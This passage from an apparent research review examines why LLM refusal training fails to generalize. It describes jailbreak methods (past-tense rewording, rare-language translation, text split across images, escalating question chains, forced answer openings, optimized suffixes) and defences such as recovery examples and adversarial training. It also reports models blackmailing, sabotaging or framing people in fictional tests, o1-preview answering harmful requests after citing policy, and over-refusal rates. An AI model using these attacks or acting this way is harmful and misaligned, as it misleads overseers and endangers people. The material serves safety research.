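Suppose that helping a person who means to commit a crime does 20 times as much harm as helping anyone else does good. The model should then answer a message if fewer than 1 in 21 of the people who send it, or about 5%, mean to commit the crime. If 30% of people who demand instructions for the crime mean to commit it, but only 2% of people who ask about its history do, a model with the same values and a perfect understanding of both messages should refuse the first and answer the second. Training it on more examples of refusal would make its policy stricter rather than fill a gap in its understanding.

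Summaries of the reasoning that o1-mini and o1-preview do before answering give some direct evidence for this reading. When the past-tense attack succeeded, the models often flagged the request as possibly harmful, then treated it as a historical reference and answered it. If those summaries are accurate, the models detected the danger but classed the request as acceptable because of its framing. Many of their answers were also less useful to an attacker than the success rates suggest. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that some answers gave general information about how to write a certain kind of article when the original request had asked for the article itself, and that some recipes lacked detail. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, both models' past-tense success rates fell to 50%.

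How much those vague answers matter depends on the purpose of the test. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a range of standards, from merely not refusing to giving help that is correct, properly ordered and complete enough to carry out. Stricter standards are better for estimating danger. Looser ones seem more relevant to studying whether refusal generalizes, since a model that gives poor help has still failed to refuse. But a general account is also the proper answer to an innocent question about history, so looser standards can count good behaviour as a jailbreak.

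Most of the results still can't be justified by the innocent reading. Llama 3 70B was instructed to count an answer as harmful only if it gave specific details that addressed the original request, and GPT-4o produced at least one such answer for 65 of the 100 requests. A model could discuss the history of a crime without supplying a method. The history is also often recent. One of the three sample rewordings that guided GPT-3.5 Turbo asked about the 2020s, and a method that worked then probably works now. Said and Sani similarly note that, for their gun prompts, instructions from 1990 are as useful to someone building a gun as a prediction about 2030. And p rises once the trick is well known, because people who want the instructions learn to ask for them as history.

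The future-tense results don't show which of the two explanations is right. Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer one hypothesis of each kind: the safety data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or the models may treat the past as more benign. Mukhopadhyay similarly suggests that safety data consist mostly of present-tense commands. Outsiders can't check the mix of tenses for commercial models, whose safety data are private. Fine-tuning on past-tense refusals stops the attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion take this as confirmation of a coverage gap, but the fine-tuning could equally work by changing what the model infers from a past-tense question.

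The two readings may also overlap. Developers include harmless questions on sensitive topics in their training data to limit over-refusal, and many of those are probably about history. A model could learn from them that historical questions are safe and apply that rule too widely. It would then be judging intent, as the innocent reading claims, but judging it poorly because of what the safety data covered.

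Models aren't very consistent about harmless requests either. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) proposes measuring how often a model accepts one paraphrase of a harmless request but refuses another, which standard tests rarely check. Such differences seem more like reactions to particular words than careful estimates of intent.

### Translation

Translation mostly avoids the objection about intent, since asking for a weapon in Bengali is no more innocent than asking in English. It was also one of the clearest early signs of a coverage problem. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, reports that Deng and colleagues showed in 2024 that models gave unsafe answers about three times as often in languages with little training data as in widely used ones. Said and Sani cite a 79% success rate for translation attacks on GPT-4 in 2023.

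The gap has since shrunk. In *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024), a translation attack included for comparison succeeded on 64% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and on none to GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or two Llama 3 models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) then repeated Deng and colleagues' test in ten languages on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026, collecting 81,900 answers. For every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rate of unsafe answers in the three rarest languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) was within one percentage point of the rate in the four best-resourced ones.

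This is good news for safety but hard to interpret. If developers added refusals in many languages, they fixed a coverage gap as supporters of the coverage account recommend. If they didn't, refusal learned mostly in English now carries over to Swahili, and safety training generalizes better than those supporters feared. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lean towards the second explanation. They cite evidence that models map different languages onto similar internal representations, and suggest that the past and present tenses stay distinct, so refusal transfers across languages but not across tenses. If so, whether an input is unlike the training data depends on how the model represents it. A sentence in Javanese may be close to its English version inside the network even though the two look very different, while a change of tense may matter more even though it alters only a few words.

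The gap has not closed for every language and model. In Said and Sani's test, GPT-5.1 gave safe answers to 45.4% of English prompts and 30.8% of Hausa ones. The difference was largest for prompts in the present tense, with 61.7% safe in English and 30.0% in Hausa. In the past tense, few answers were safe in either language (16.7% in English and 15.0% in Hausa). Gemini 3 Pro was about equally weak in both languages, and Claude Opus 4.5 was safer in Hausa (44.6%) than in English (37.1%). Said and Sani think Claude refuses more when it is uncertain about a prompt, though they did not measure its uncertainty. Hausa was not among the ten languages in *ROK-FORTRESS*, and Said and Sani's prompts concerned local crimes that safety data may rarely mention, so either the language or the subject could explain GPT-5.1's results.

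### Splitting a request or turning it into images

Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, turn the idea behind these tests into a definition. Two inputs are equivalent if they convey the same core meaning and are equally harmful. Requiring equal harm excludes rewordings that make a request more innocent. A model is safe across a given change of form if a safe answer to one version guarantees a safe answer to the other. The paper lists tense among the changes that affect safety, but translation, splitting a text over several messages and printing it in an image fit the definition of equivalence more clearly.

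One experiment compared sending the same harmful text in a single message with spreading it over several. Average success was similar, at 21.0% for a single message and 24.1% for several. Some prompts in both versions included a hint about how the answer should begin. This adds pressure to comply, but it can't explain a difference between the versions because it was the same in both. The two versions didn't always succeed with the same attacks. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several messages and 8.3% only in a single one. Those percentages could come from as few as 12 successful attacks, with five that worked only over several messages and one that worked only in a single message. Repeating an identical prompt would also produce some disagreement.

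The image experiment gives stronger results. The researchers wrote 500 harmful requests and presented them as ordinary text, as one image of the text, as text split across several images, and in a code that uses background colours to link words across images. They ran each version three times and counted any answer that GPT-4, using a scoring guide, rated above zero for harmful engagement.

| Model | Text | One image | Several images | Colour code, several images |
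|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 10% | 27% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 0% | 25% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 13% | 37% | 50% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 3% | 2% | 46% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 72% | 30% | 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 23% | 26% | 24% |

Every model answered harmful requests far more often in at least one format than in plain text. That fits the coverage account well, because the harmful content is the same in every format. But the format that worked best varied between models. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave harmful answers most often in the single-image format, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet never gave one. Different companies may have covered different formats in their safety data, or the models may differ in how well they read images. The colour code also gives the model a puzzle to solve, so it has some of the same ambiguity as Base64.

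Reading ability affects the results for rarer languages. Broomfield and colleagues also tested Welsh and Tamil, and found that models understood 44.82% of those requests as text but only 2.83% as images. A low jailbreak success rate on Tamil images is therefore almost no evidence about refusal. However, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 86% of requests in single images of Welsh text, which is hard to reconcile with such poor comprehension.

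Invented language games test refusal in forms that no safety dataset could have covered. The user sets rules for altering words, and the conversation continues under those rules. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 93% of requests made this way, GPT-4o mini to 89% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 83%. When researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to refuse harmful requests in some of the games, it still failed to refuse them in others. Its refusals apparently depended on the particular rules in the training examples.

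Broomfield and colleagues propose a defence in which the model first rewrites the input as a plain English instruction that states its core intent. If the model refuses the rewritten version, the user gets that refusal; otherwise, the model answers the original. On the image attacks that worked best against GPT-4o, this cut the success rate from 44% to 6% and raised refusals of harmless inputs only from 13% to 17%. The defence involved no retraining, so the model could already understand these requests and already tended to refuse them, but it failed to apply that tendency when the requests came in an unusual form. Rewriting also removes the puzzle, and with it the pull towards solving it, which an advocate of the override account could offer as an alternative explanation. However, splitting alone made attacks using plain images without any code more successful on several models.

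Models can also refuse requests because of an unusual format, regardless of content. In the same study, a Claude Sonnet model refused 69.44% of harmless requests in odd image formats. The researchers suspect that such formats are more common in its safety data than in the rest of its training data. If so, a low attack success rate on an unfamiliar format may mean only that the model refuses nearly everything in that format.

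### When each question looks harmless

Ren and colleagues go furthest in rewording requests, but their prompts are no longer equivalent to the original requests, and that equivalence is what makes the other tests informative. The "natural distribution shifts" in their title are harmless-looking prompts that are related to a harmful topic and common in pretraining data but missing from safety data. For each harmful request, GPT-4o lists people, books, organizations and other things connected with the topic. It picks one as a starting point and writes up to five questions that lead gradually towards the harmful information. If the target model refuses, GPT-4o can revise the question to avoid the words that caused the refusal.

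With three starting points per request, the method succeeded on 84.5% of requests to GPT-4o, 78.5% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 60.0% to o1-preview, as judged by GPT-4o. The best of the nine other attacks that the researchers tried on o1-preview reached 14.0%. On GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 51.0% with two questions to 84.5% with five. Llama Guard 2, a filter that estimates how likely a message is to be unsafe, rated the questions much less harmful than the original requests.

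Calling this method "natural" is generous. An ordinary user could ask any one of the questions, but an attacker chooses and revises them to reach a particular goal, so the method is as much adversarial search as distribution shift. The revisions are not essential, since the attack's average success rate across five models was still 72.7% without them. The bigger difficulty is that the early questions are innocent, and a model should answer them. The model fails later, when it keeps going even though the answers add up to something harmful. o1-preview produced reasoning that first mentioned following OpenAI's policies and then listed the steps for answering anyway.

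Inferring a hidden purpose is hard even for people. Timm and colleagues' human reviewers sometimes disagreed about how harmful prompts on chemicals and explosives were when the prompts deliberately left the intent unstated. Models seem to have a similar problem when they have to infer a harmful purpose. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) hid harmful objectives in fragments across a long text and tested two safety-trained versions of a small reasoning model. Both refused every objective that the text stated directly, but they refused less reliably when they had to piece the objective together. They missed some of these requests even though the extra safety training had made them refuse far more harmless ones, up from 1.6% to 41.2% in one version and 36.4% in the other.

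## Adding missing examples to the safety data

If models answer harmful questions about the past because their safety data contain too few such questions, adding more should solve the problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where their past-tense attack had succeeded for 74% of requests.

### Refusals in the past tense

They split JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests at random into two halves. From the first half they produced 394 past-tense rewordings and paired each with the same short refusal. They mixed these with ordinary conversations from a public dataset, to limit over-refusal, and trained the model on the mixture through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Then they attacked it with past-tense versions of the other 50 requests, allowing 20 attempts at each. The table gives the success rates, as judged by GPT-4, and the share of 100 harmless requests on similar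 topics that the model refused.

| Refusals as a share of the training data | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

When refusals made up 5% of the training data, none of up to 1,000 attempts succeeded on 50 requests the model had never trained on. The earlier 74% success rate appears to cover all 100 requests, but this matters little for a drop this large. The model had learned to refuse harmful questions about the past in general, as the coverage account predicts. The worst-case account predicts that new attempts of the same kind would still work, but 20 automatic rewordings per request may have been too weak a search to find them.

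The override account is harder to rule out. All four mixtures contained the same 394 past-tense refusals, and the researchers varied only the number of ordinary conversations, from about 19,300 in the 2% mixture to about 900 in the 30% one. Yet the attack succeeded on 12 of the 50 requests with the 2% model and on none with the 5% model, whose training gave refusal more weight relative to ordinary helpfulness. Over-refusal also rose from 6% to 22% between these two models, so part of the gain probably came from a greater readiness to refuse anything suspicious. The experiment did not include a copy trained on 394 present-tense refusals, which would have helped to separate the two effects. If that copy had also resisted past-tense attacks, the missing tense could not have been the main problem. The researchers also did not test the tuned models on other kinds of attack.

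However, the extra data did more than trade one error for another, because the model trained on the 2% mixture had lower rates of both errors than Llama 3 8B, the researchers' reference point. Llama 3 8B refused 19% of the harmless requests, and the past-tense attack still worked on 27% of the harmful ones.

Better harmless examples might improve the trade-off further. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to phrases that a model comes to associate with harm during safety training. Like "kill" in questions about Linux, words such as "inject", "drop" and "execute" have innocent technical uses. Developers usually add general-purpose harmless examples, but these rarely use the phrases innocently, so they don't correct the association. The researchers extracted the phrases from the harmful training data and built 248 harmless examples around them. These gave a better balance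 between safety and over-refusal than roughly 22,000 general-purpose examples.

On this view, over-refusal is also partly a coverage problem. Models refuse harmless requests that resemble the harmful training data, just as they fail to refuse harmful requests that look different from it. For a model trained to refuse harmful requests in the past tense, the matching harmless examples would be innocent questions about history. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used general conversations instead, and they did not report how often the tuned models refused innocent historical questions, where the new training seems most likely to cause over-refusal.

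### Safety in the first few words

Adding past-tense requests fills a gap in the questions that safety training covers. There may be another gap in the answers, which a model writes one token at a time. If x is a harmful request and h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on are the tokens of a harmful answer, the probability of the whole answer is

π(h₁ | x) × π(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the chance that the model begins with a compliant token. Suppose training cuts that chance to one in 1,000, but the model still finishes the harmful answer 90% of the time once it has written such a token. The model then looks very safe on plain requests, but an attacker who can supply the first token gets a harmful answer 90% of the time.

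Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment and argue that it is common. To measure it, they took the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a public safety test, and got a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a harmful answer to each. They then compared a safety-trained chat model with the base model it came from, by calculating at each position k

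KL( π_chat(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) )

where y is the harmful answer. This measures how differently the two models would predict the next token, given the request and the part of the answer already written. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the difference was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted its continuation much as the base model did.

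A falling curve is not conclusive, because any two language models will probably agree more as a text goes on and the earlier words make the later ones easier to guess. But Qi and colleagues also tested the idea more directly by starting the base models' answers with the opening words of a refusal. Without these words, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. The rate fell to 14.4% when the answer began with "I apologize" and to 2.1% when it began with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma's base model, the corresponding rates were 85.4%, 14.1% and 1.0%.

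These base models had received no safety training, but they looked safe because they had learned in pretraining that text that starts as a refusal nearly always continues as one. A developer can therefore get a model to pass ordinary safety tests by teaching it only to begin with a refusal when a request looks harmful. The Llama 2 chat model seems to have learned something close to this, since it began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

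Ordinary training does little to teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. In supervised fine-tuning, people write refusals that start at the first word, since nobody would naturally write half of a harmful answer and then decline. In reinforcement learning, a model that almost always opens with a refusal almost never generates a harmful opening, so training has little chance to penalize what would come next. Later theoretical work offers a proof of a similar point.

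The obvious way to exploit this is to write the start of the answer for the model. Anyone running an open-weight model can do this, and some companies have let paying customers do it to control the format of answers. As Qi and colleagues supplied more tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to more than half.

### Teaching a model to change course

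Qi and colleagues then created the missing examples. Each of their "safety recovery" examples combines a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The model reads the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and training raises the probability that it then writes the refusal. In half the cases k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal. In the other half k is a random number from 1 to 100, so the refusal begins partway through the harmful answer. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes a related method, Decoupled Refusal Training, which also teaches models to begin refusing at different points in an answer.

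The full objective, which training makes as small as possible, is

α · E[ −log π(r | x, h₁ … hₖ) ] + (1 − α) · E[ −log π(y′ | x′) ]

The first term is small when the model refuses at the right point. In the second, x′ is a harmless instruction and y′ is the model's answer to it before this training, so the term discourages changes to ordinary behaviour. The researchers set α to 0.2 and used only 256 recovery examples. Meta had not published its safety data for Llama 2, so they could not rerun the original training with the examples included and instead applied the extra training to the finished 7B chat model.

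| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Forced opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forced opening of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Forced opening of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Forced opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
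| Changed sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are two more public sets of harmful requests. Tuning made the model slightly less useful for ordinary requests. In a standard comparison against an older OpenAI model, a judge preferred the tuned model's answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

Adding 256 examples removed most of the weakness to forced openings, which fits poorly with the usual classification of jailbreaks. Wei and colleagues classed attacks that dictate an eager opening as competing objectives, a kind of conflict they did not expect more data to remove.

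Models do tend to continue an opening coherently. Even base models tend to keep refusing when their answers are forced to begin with a refusal. But in Llama 2, this tendency seems to have led to harmful answers mainly because safety training had never opposed it at that point in an answer. The override account is therefore right about what drives the harmful answer, but the remedy is the one the coverage account predicts. Even when an attack is classified as "competing objectives", more data may still stop it.

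This conclusion has limits. In Wei and colleagues' version of the attack, the prompt tells the model how to begin its answer, so the model has to follow that instruction and then continue from the opening it wrote. Qi and colleagues put the opening directly in the answer, which tests only the continuation. Their test was also close to their training, since the test openings were up to 40 tokens long and those in the recovery examples were up to 100. Half of the training cases were ordinary refusals, which might account for some of the gain, but probably not much, because the model had already had plenty of training on ordinary refusals.

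In the attack that changes the sampling settings, the attacker sends a plain harmful request and only adjusts how randomly the model picks its words. The request is familiar, so a coverage account that considers only requests can't explain why the attack works. Shallow alignment can explain it, because more random sampling sometimes produces a compliant first word, and the model then continues from its own unfamiliar half-written answer. If the coverage account counts that half-written answer as part of the input, it explains both the attack and why recovery examples helped so much.

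However, stretching the account this far makes it harder to refute. Nearly every successful jailbreak produces some half-written answer that the safety data lacked, so a defender of the account could blame almost any failure on a gap in the data. The account remains a useful hypothesis only if researchers can use it to predict which added examples will stop which attacks.

Recovery examples helped least against optimized suffixes. They cut the success rate of forced openings by more than 90%, but that of suffixes by only 50% on HEx-PHI and 71% on AdvBench. The search for a suffix usually aims to make an agreeable opening likely, so a model that can recover from such openings should resist most of the resulting suffixes. Suffixes still worked on about one request in five. Perhaps some also weaken refusal later in the answer, or perhaps the recovery examples did not carry over to every state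 that a suffix can produce. The worst-case account predicts such persistent failures under search.

### From trained attacks to untrained ones

Developers can't list every kind of attack in advance, so the value of added examples depends heavily on whether they help against kinds they don't include. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* reports the most discouraging result. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 unfinished harmful requests that ended with a bare comma, a phrase that introduces an example, or a phrase that introduces a method. They then tested it on harmful requests from a different source, using nine kinds of ending. The training made the model more vulnerable to most other kinds of unfinished request. The main exception was an ending that starts a numbered list of steps.

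Among the trained endings, only the one that introduces a method became clearly safer. The researchers suggest that the model used it as a shortcut. That phrase is distinctive, while commas and examples are too common in harmless text to be good warning signs. Qwen3 4B gave harmful answers more often after the same kind of training. It tends to steer risky prompts towards a safe interpretation, and the researchers think that forcing it to refuse abruptly disrupted this habit.

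These failures may be less relevant to normal use than they seem. Chat models usually receive requests in a fixed format with special markers around the user's message. With this format, unfinished requests succeeded on the original Llama 3.1 8B about as often as complete ones, at 18.2% and 16.7%. Without it, the rates were 57.9% and 32.9%. Much of Llama's weakness therefore comes from leaving out the format that its safety training presumably used. This is also a coverage gap, but adding three kinds of sentence ending to the safety data would not fill it. Qwen3 4B, by contrast, was less safe with its chat format than without it.

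A wider range of training attacks seems to help more. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, trained one language model to rewrite harmful requests so that Llama 3.1 8B would answer them. They gave the attacking model no examples of jailbreaks. It learned by trial and error, with a reward equal to

(how specific and convincing the harmful answer is, or zero for a refusal) × (how well the answer serves the original request)

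Multiplying the two scores gave the attacker almost no reward for turning a harmful request into a harmless one. The researchers trained Llama to refuse about 800 successful rewrites and about 800 plain harmful requests. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, it refused 48% of the rewrites, up from none. A second stage used the best of these refusals as training examples, along with an equal number of harmless conversations.

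They tested the resulting model on five established attack methods not used in training. Its average StrongREJECT score, which is zero for a refusal and rises towards one as a harmful answer becomes more specific and convincing, fell by 43.2%. The researchers report that an otherwise identical model trained on a single fixed family of attacks did not generalize in this way. This comparison is close to a clean test of coverage because only the variety of the safety data changed.

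How far the model generalized is less clear, because several of the five methods, though new as algorithms, use persuasion, personas or fiction, and the attacking model had probably discovered similar tricks. The gains were largest on three such methods and smaller, at 20% to 28%, on one that revises its request after each refusal. Translation into rare languages, the method least like the training attacks, became slightly more effective on JailbreakBench, where its score rose from 0.040 to 0.115. A set of hand-written role-play jailbreaks still succeeded 27.8% of the time. The training seems to protect better against new attacks that resemble the training attacks, which fits the coverage account but is only moderately encouraging for developers.

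The training also had side effects. The model refused none of 100 plain harmless instructions, but these came from the same dataset as the harmless training examples. On another test, it refused more harmless requests that involved fiction or role play, much as Claude v1.3 had refused harmless questions inside role-play scripts. Its score for general conversation fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. Since StrongREJECT gives lower scores to vague answers, some of the apparent safety gain could come from the model becoming less capable.

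If variety matters, developers need to know which attacks to include. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, found that how often an attack breaks the model is a poor guide. They measured how often each of ten types of attack succeeded against an undefended Llama 3 8B. They then defended the model with examples of one type at a time and scored its safety against held-out attacks. The ranking of attack types by success rate was only weakly correlated with their ranking by safety score, at 0.215, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation.

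| Attack type | Success on the undefended model | Safety score after defending with it | Rank as an attack | Rank as a lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized suffix | 62% | 0.846 | 1st | 7th |
| Refusal suppression | 27% | 0.904 | 2nd | 1st |
| Role play | 0% | 0.890 | 9th | 2nd |

The role-play result is hard to explain by coverage alone. The undefended model already resisted every role-play attack, so there was no visible gap to fill. Adding role-play examples still helped more than adding examples of the most effective attack. The role-play examples may have strengthened refusal in general, which is closer to the fix that follows from the override account.

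This comparison is weaker evidence about safety training than it looks. Zhou and colleagues obtained the ranking by placing the examples in the model's prompt, without changing its weights. Examples in a prompt may mostly trigger caution the model has already learned. The safety scores in the table are also close together, and a correlation based on ten items is very uncertain.

The study's main proposal concerns combinations of attacks. If v(S) is the model's safety after defending with a set S of attacks, then adding attack a improves it by v(S ∪ {a}) − v(S). The Shapley value, from game theory, averages this improvement over every possible order of adding the attacks. An attack that exposes the same weakness as the others has a low Shapley value, while one that exposes a different weakness has a higher one. The best individual attacks don't necessarily make the best set, so the researchers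 also searched for good sets directly.

On another model, Ministral 3 8B, again with examples in the prompt, the best pair the researchers' search found scored 0.854 on a scale that also counted over-refusal. The two most successful attacks scored 0.572 as a pair. Random pairs averaged 0.618 and random sets of four averaged 0.534, so adding more types did not reliably help. The researchers averaged five random sets of each size, which is a small sample, and they chose their own sets using the same score they report, which inflates their result. Even so, the figures are evidence against simply collecting as many kinds of jailbreak as possible.

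One reason may be that, as with translations, attacks that look very different to people can be similar inside a model. In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity just before it began its answer. Families of jailbreak with very different wording overlapped substantially in this activity. When the researchers chose training examples to cover the main directions of variation in the activity, the model became more resistant with fewer examples than when they chose for variety of wording.

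This could explain why training sometimes carries over to an attack that looks unrelated and sometimes fails on a closely related one. But a model also commits to refusing or complying at the first word of its answer. Two attacks could look alike at that point because they lead to the same decision, even if the model reached it in different ways.

### Training on cases and training on reasons

All of these experiments test which requests to add, but the responses paired with those requests may matter as much. Andriushchenko and Flammarion paired every past-tense request with the same bare refusal, which doesn't indicate what made the request harmful. A model could fit such examples by learning to recognize the harm, or by learning to refuse historical questions on dangerous subjects.

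In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared examples that only demonstrate the right behaviour with examples that also explain it. They tested whether Claude would misbehave in fictional situations where it could pursue its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Nobody asked Claude to do these things or disguised a harmful request, so the results apply to jailbreaks only by analogy.

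The researchers attribute the misbehavior to a gap in the safety data. Nearly all of the safety data Anthropic used to train Claude 4 was ordinary chat without tools, but in the tests the model acted through tools. The researchers think Claude fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters, many of whom behave badly in fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name.

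Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 situations much like those in the tests, in which the assistant always behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then added instructions to think about ethics when generating new answers to the same sort of situations, and deleted those instructions before training. The assistant acted equally well in both sets, but the new answers discussed its values and obligations more often. Training on the new answers reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

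| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Test-like situations, good behaviour only (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Test-like situations, good behaviour with ethical reasoning (about 30 million tokens) | about 3% |
| The same, with more data (about 85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

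Both sets contained the same kind of situations, so better coverage of inputs can't explain the drop from 15% to 3%. The amount of data probably can't either, since the pattern was similar when the researchers cut the sets to 8,000 conversations each.

The last row is stronger evidence against a simple coverage account. In this set, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, so Claude uses no tools and has no chance to misbehave. These examples were much less like the tests than the other sets, yet 3 million tokens of them worked about as well as 85 million tokens of close matches. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude normally rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how it should think and behave. When the researchers skipped that step, misbehaviour rose back to 19%.

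Training on the advice also generalized better to other situations. A model trained on it did best in the main category of a broader automated audit, while training on the test-like situations lowered the test scores without a matching improvement in the audit. Kutasov and colleagues report a similar pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on test-like situations, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in very different situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not train on test-like situations. The two models also differ in other ways.

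Adding variety to the safety data still helped. In another experiment, the researchers took safety training in which users made harmful requests or attempted jailbreaks, and kept the users' messages unchanged. They added more varied background instructions, along with descriptions of tools that Claude didn't need to use. Misbehaviour in the tests then fell slightly but significantly faster during training. Changing only the context around the requests improved behaviour in a setting that the training had never included, which is good evidence that the original data were too narrow.

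Explanations might help less against jailbreaks than in the misbehaviour tests, where nobody was trying to talk Claude out of its principles. A jailbreaker can invent a story in which those principles seem to permit an answer. Some models also reason about their rules and then break them, as o1-preview did under Ren and colleagues' attack. Kutasov and colleagues think it sensible to train directly against a narrow problem, such as one specific jailbreak, but object to doing so when the failure is a symptom of something broader.

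It isn't yet clear which description fits past-tense rewording. A fairly simple experiment that could help would keep the same 394 requests but replace the fixed refusal with answers that explain why asking about the past doesn't make the information safer. If the model then also became better at resisting translation and role play, without refusing more questions about history, that would mean the original data lacked explanations more than it lacked past-tense examples.

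## Adversarial training and the gap it leaves

Developers have to collect new safety examples before training on them, so an attacker can look for whatever they missed. In adversarial training, an algorithm searches at each step for the disturbance that would do the most damage to the current model, and the model trains on the result. This looks like the natural remedy if jailbreaks work because a determined search can always find errors. But it may not help enough if they work because safety training covers too few kinds of request, since the algorithm would be searching around those same few requests.

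### Training against the worst case

The method comes from research on image classifiers. Training looks for the model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where x is a training input, y the correct output, δ a disturbance and Δ the set of disturbances the attacker may use. L is the loss, a number that is high when the model does badly.

Each round first holds the model fixed and searches Δ for the disturbance that raises the loss most, then holds that disturbance fixed and adjusts θ to lower the loss. The old disturbance now raises the loss less, so the next round needs a new search. For example, if a model has a loss of 0.1 on some input, three possible disturbances might raise it to 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0. Ordinary training uses the undisturbed input, where the loss is already low, so it barely changes the model. Adversarial training with a good search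 trains on the disturbance that raises the loss to 2.0. A poor search might find only the one that raises it to 0.5, leaving the worst weakness in place.

Language models need a different loss, because a request has many acceptable answers. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, pair each harmful request x with a refusal r and a harmful answer h. The search looks for the δ that makes h most likely, and training then minimizes

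log p(h | x + δ) − log p(r | x + δ) − log p(y′ | x′)

The first term makes the harmful answer less likely and the second makes the refusal more likely. The third rewards normal answers y′ to harmless prompts x′. Without it, a model can learn to refuse everything.

### Where to search

Methods differ mainly in what the perturbation δ can change. R2D2 searches for a text suffix that gets the model to give the harmful answer. This search is slow because it has to try many candidates. Xhonneux and colleagues count about 2,570 passes through the network for each adversarial example and about 166 million for the whole training run.

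Their own method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), searches over embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts tokens before processing them. Unlike tokens, which can only be swapped for other tokens, these numbers can be adjusted gradually, so the algorithm can calculate which changes make the harmful answer more likely. CAT makes ten such adjustments and limits how far each embedding may move. It needs about 20 passes through the model per example and 234,000 in total.

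The disturbed embeddings usually don't match any text anyone could type, so it was not obvious that training on them would stop real jailbreaks. On Mistral 7B, CAT cut the success rate of optimized suffixes from 87.5% to 17.5% on 40 requests. But an attack called PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, still succeeded on 77.5%, down from 90%. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the disturbances from a closely related method, nearly all the protection against suffixes disappeared. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) tries to explain CAT's benefits theoretically.

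A better search did not make up for narrow training data. The harmful requests in the usual training set are mostly commands. While chatting with the R2D2 model, Xhonneux and colleagues found that it refused a harmful command but answered the same request phrased as a polite question. It also refused a command to tell a story, and it answered only 42.5% of a set of 40 harmless commands. They blame the uniform grammar of the training requests. The politeness problem was smaller when they measured it. R2D2 gave harmful answers to 12.5% of polite harmful requests, compared with 52.5% for a similar undefended model, although the judge missed some harmful answers. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that R2D2 had a much worse problem with past-tense questions.

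Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the network's hidden-layer activations instead of its embeddings. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) changes both the text and the embeddings. It first rewrites the harmful request persuasively, then searches for a perturbation around the rewritten version, so it starts from points that CAT might never reach.

Dékány and colleagues score models by the share of requests for which at least one attack on a list succeeds. On Zephyr 7B, with seven attacks and 40 requests, this share was 70.0% for CAT and 77.5% for training on rewritten requests alone. Rewriting attacks still had success rates around 40% against CAT, while optimized suffixes worked on 55.0% of requests against the model trained on rewrites. Alternating between the two kinds of training lowered the share of requests broken by at least one attack to 22.5%, and MixAT lowered it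 to 15.0%.

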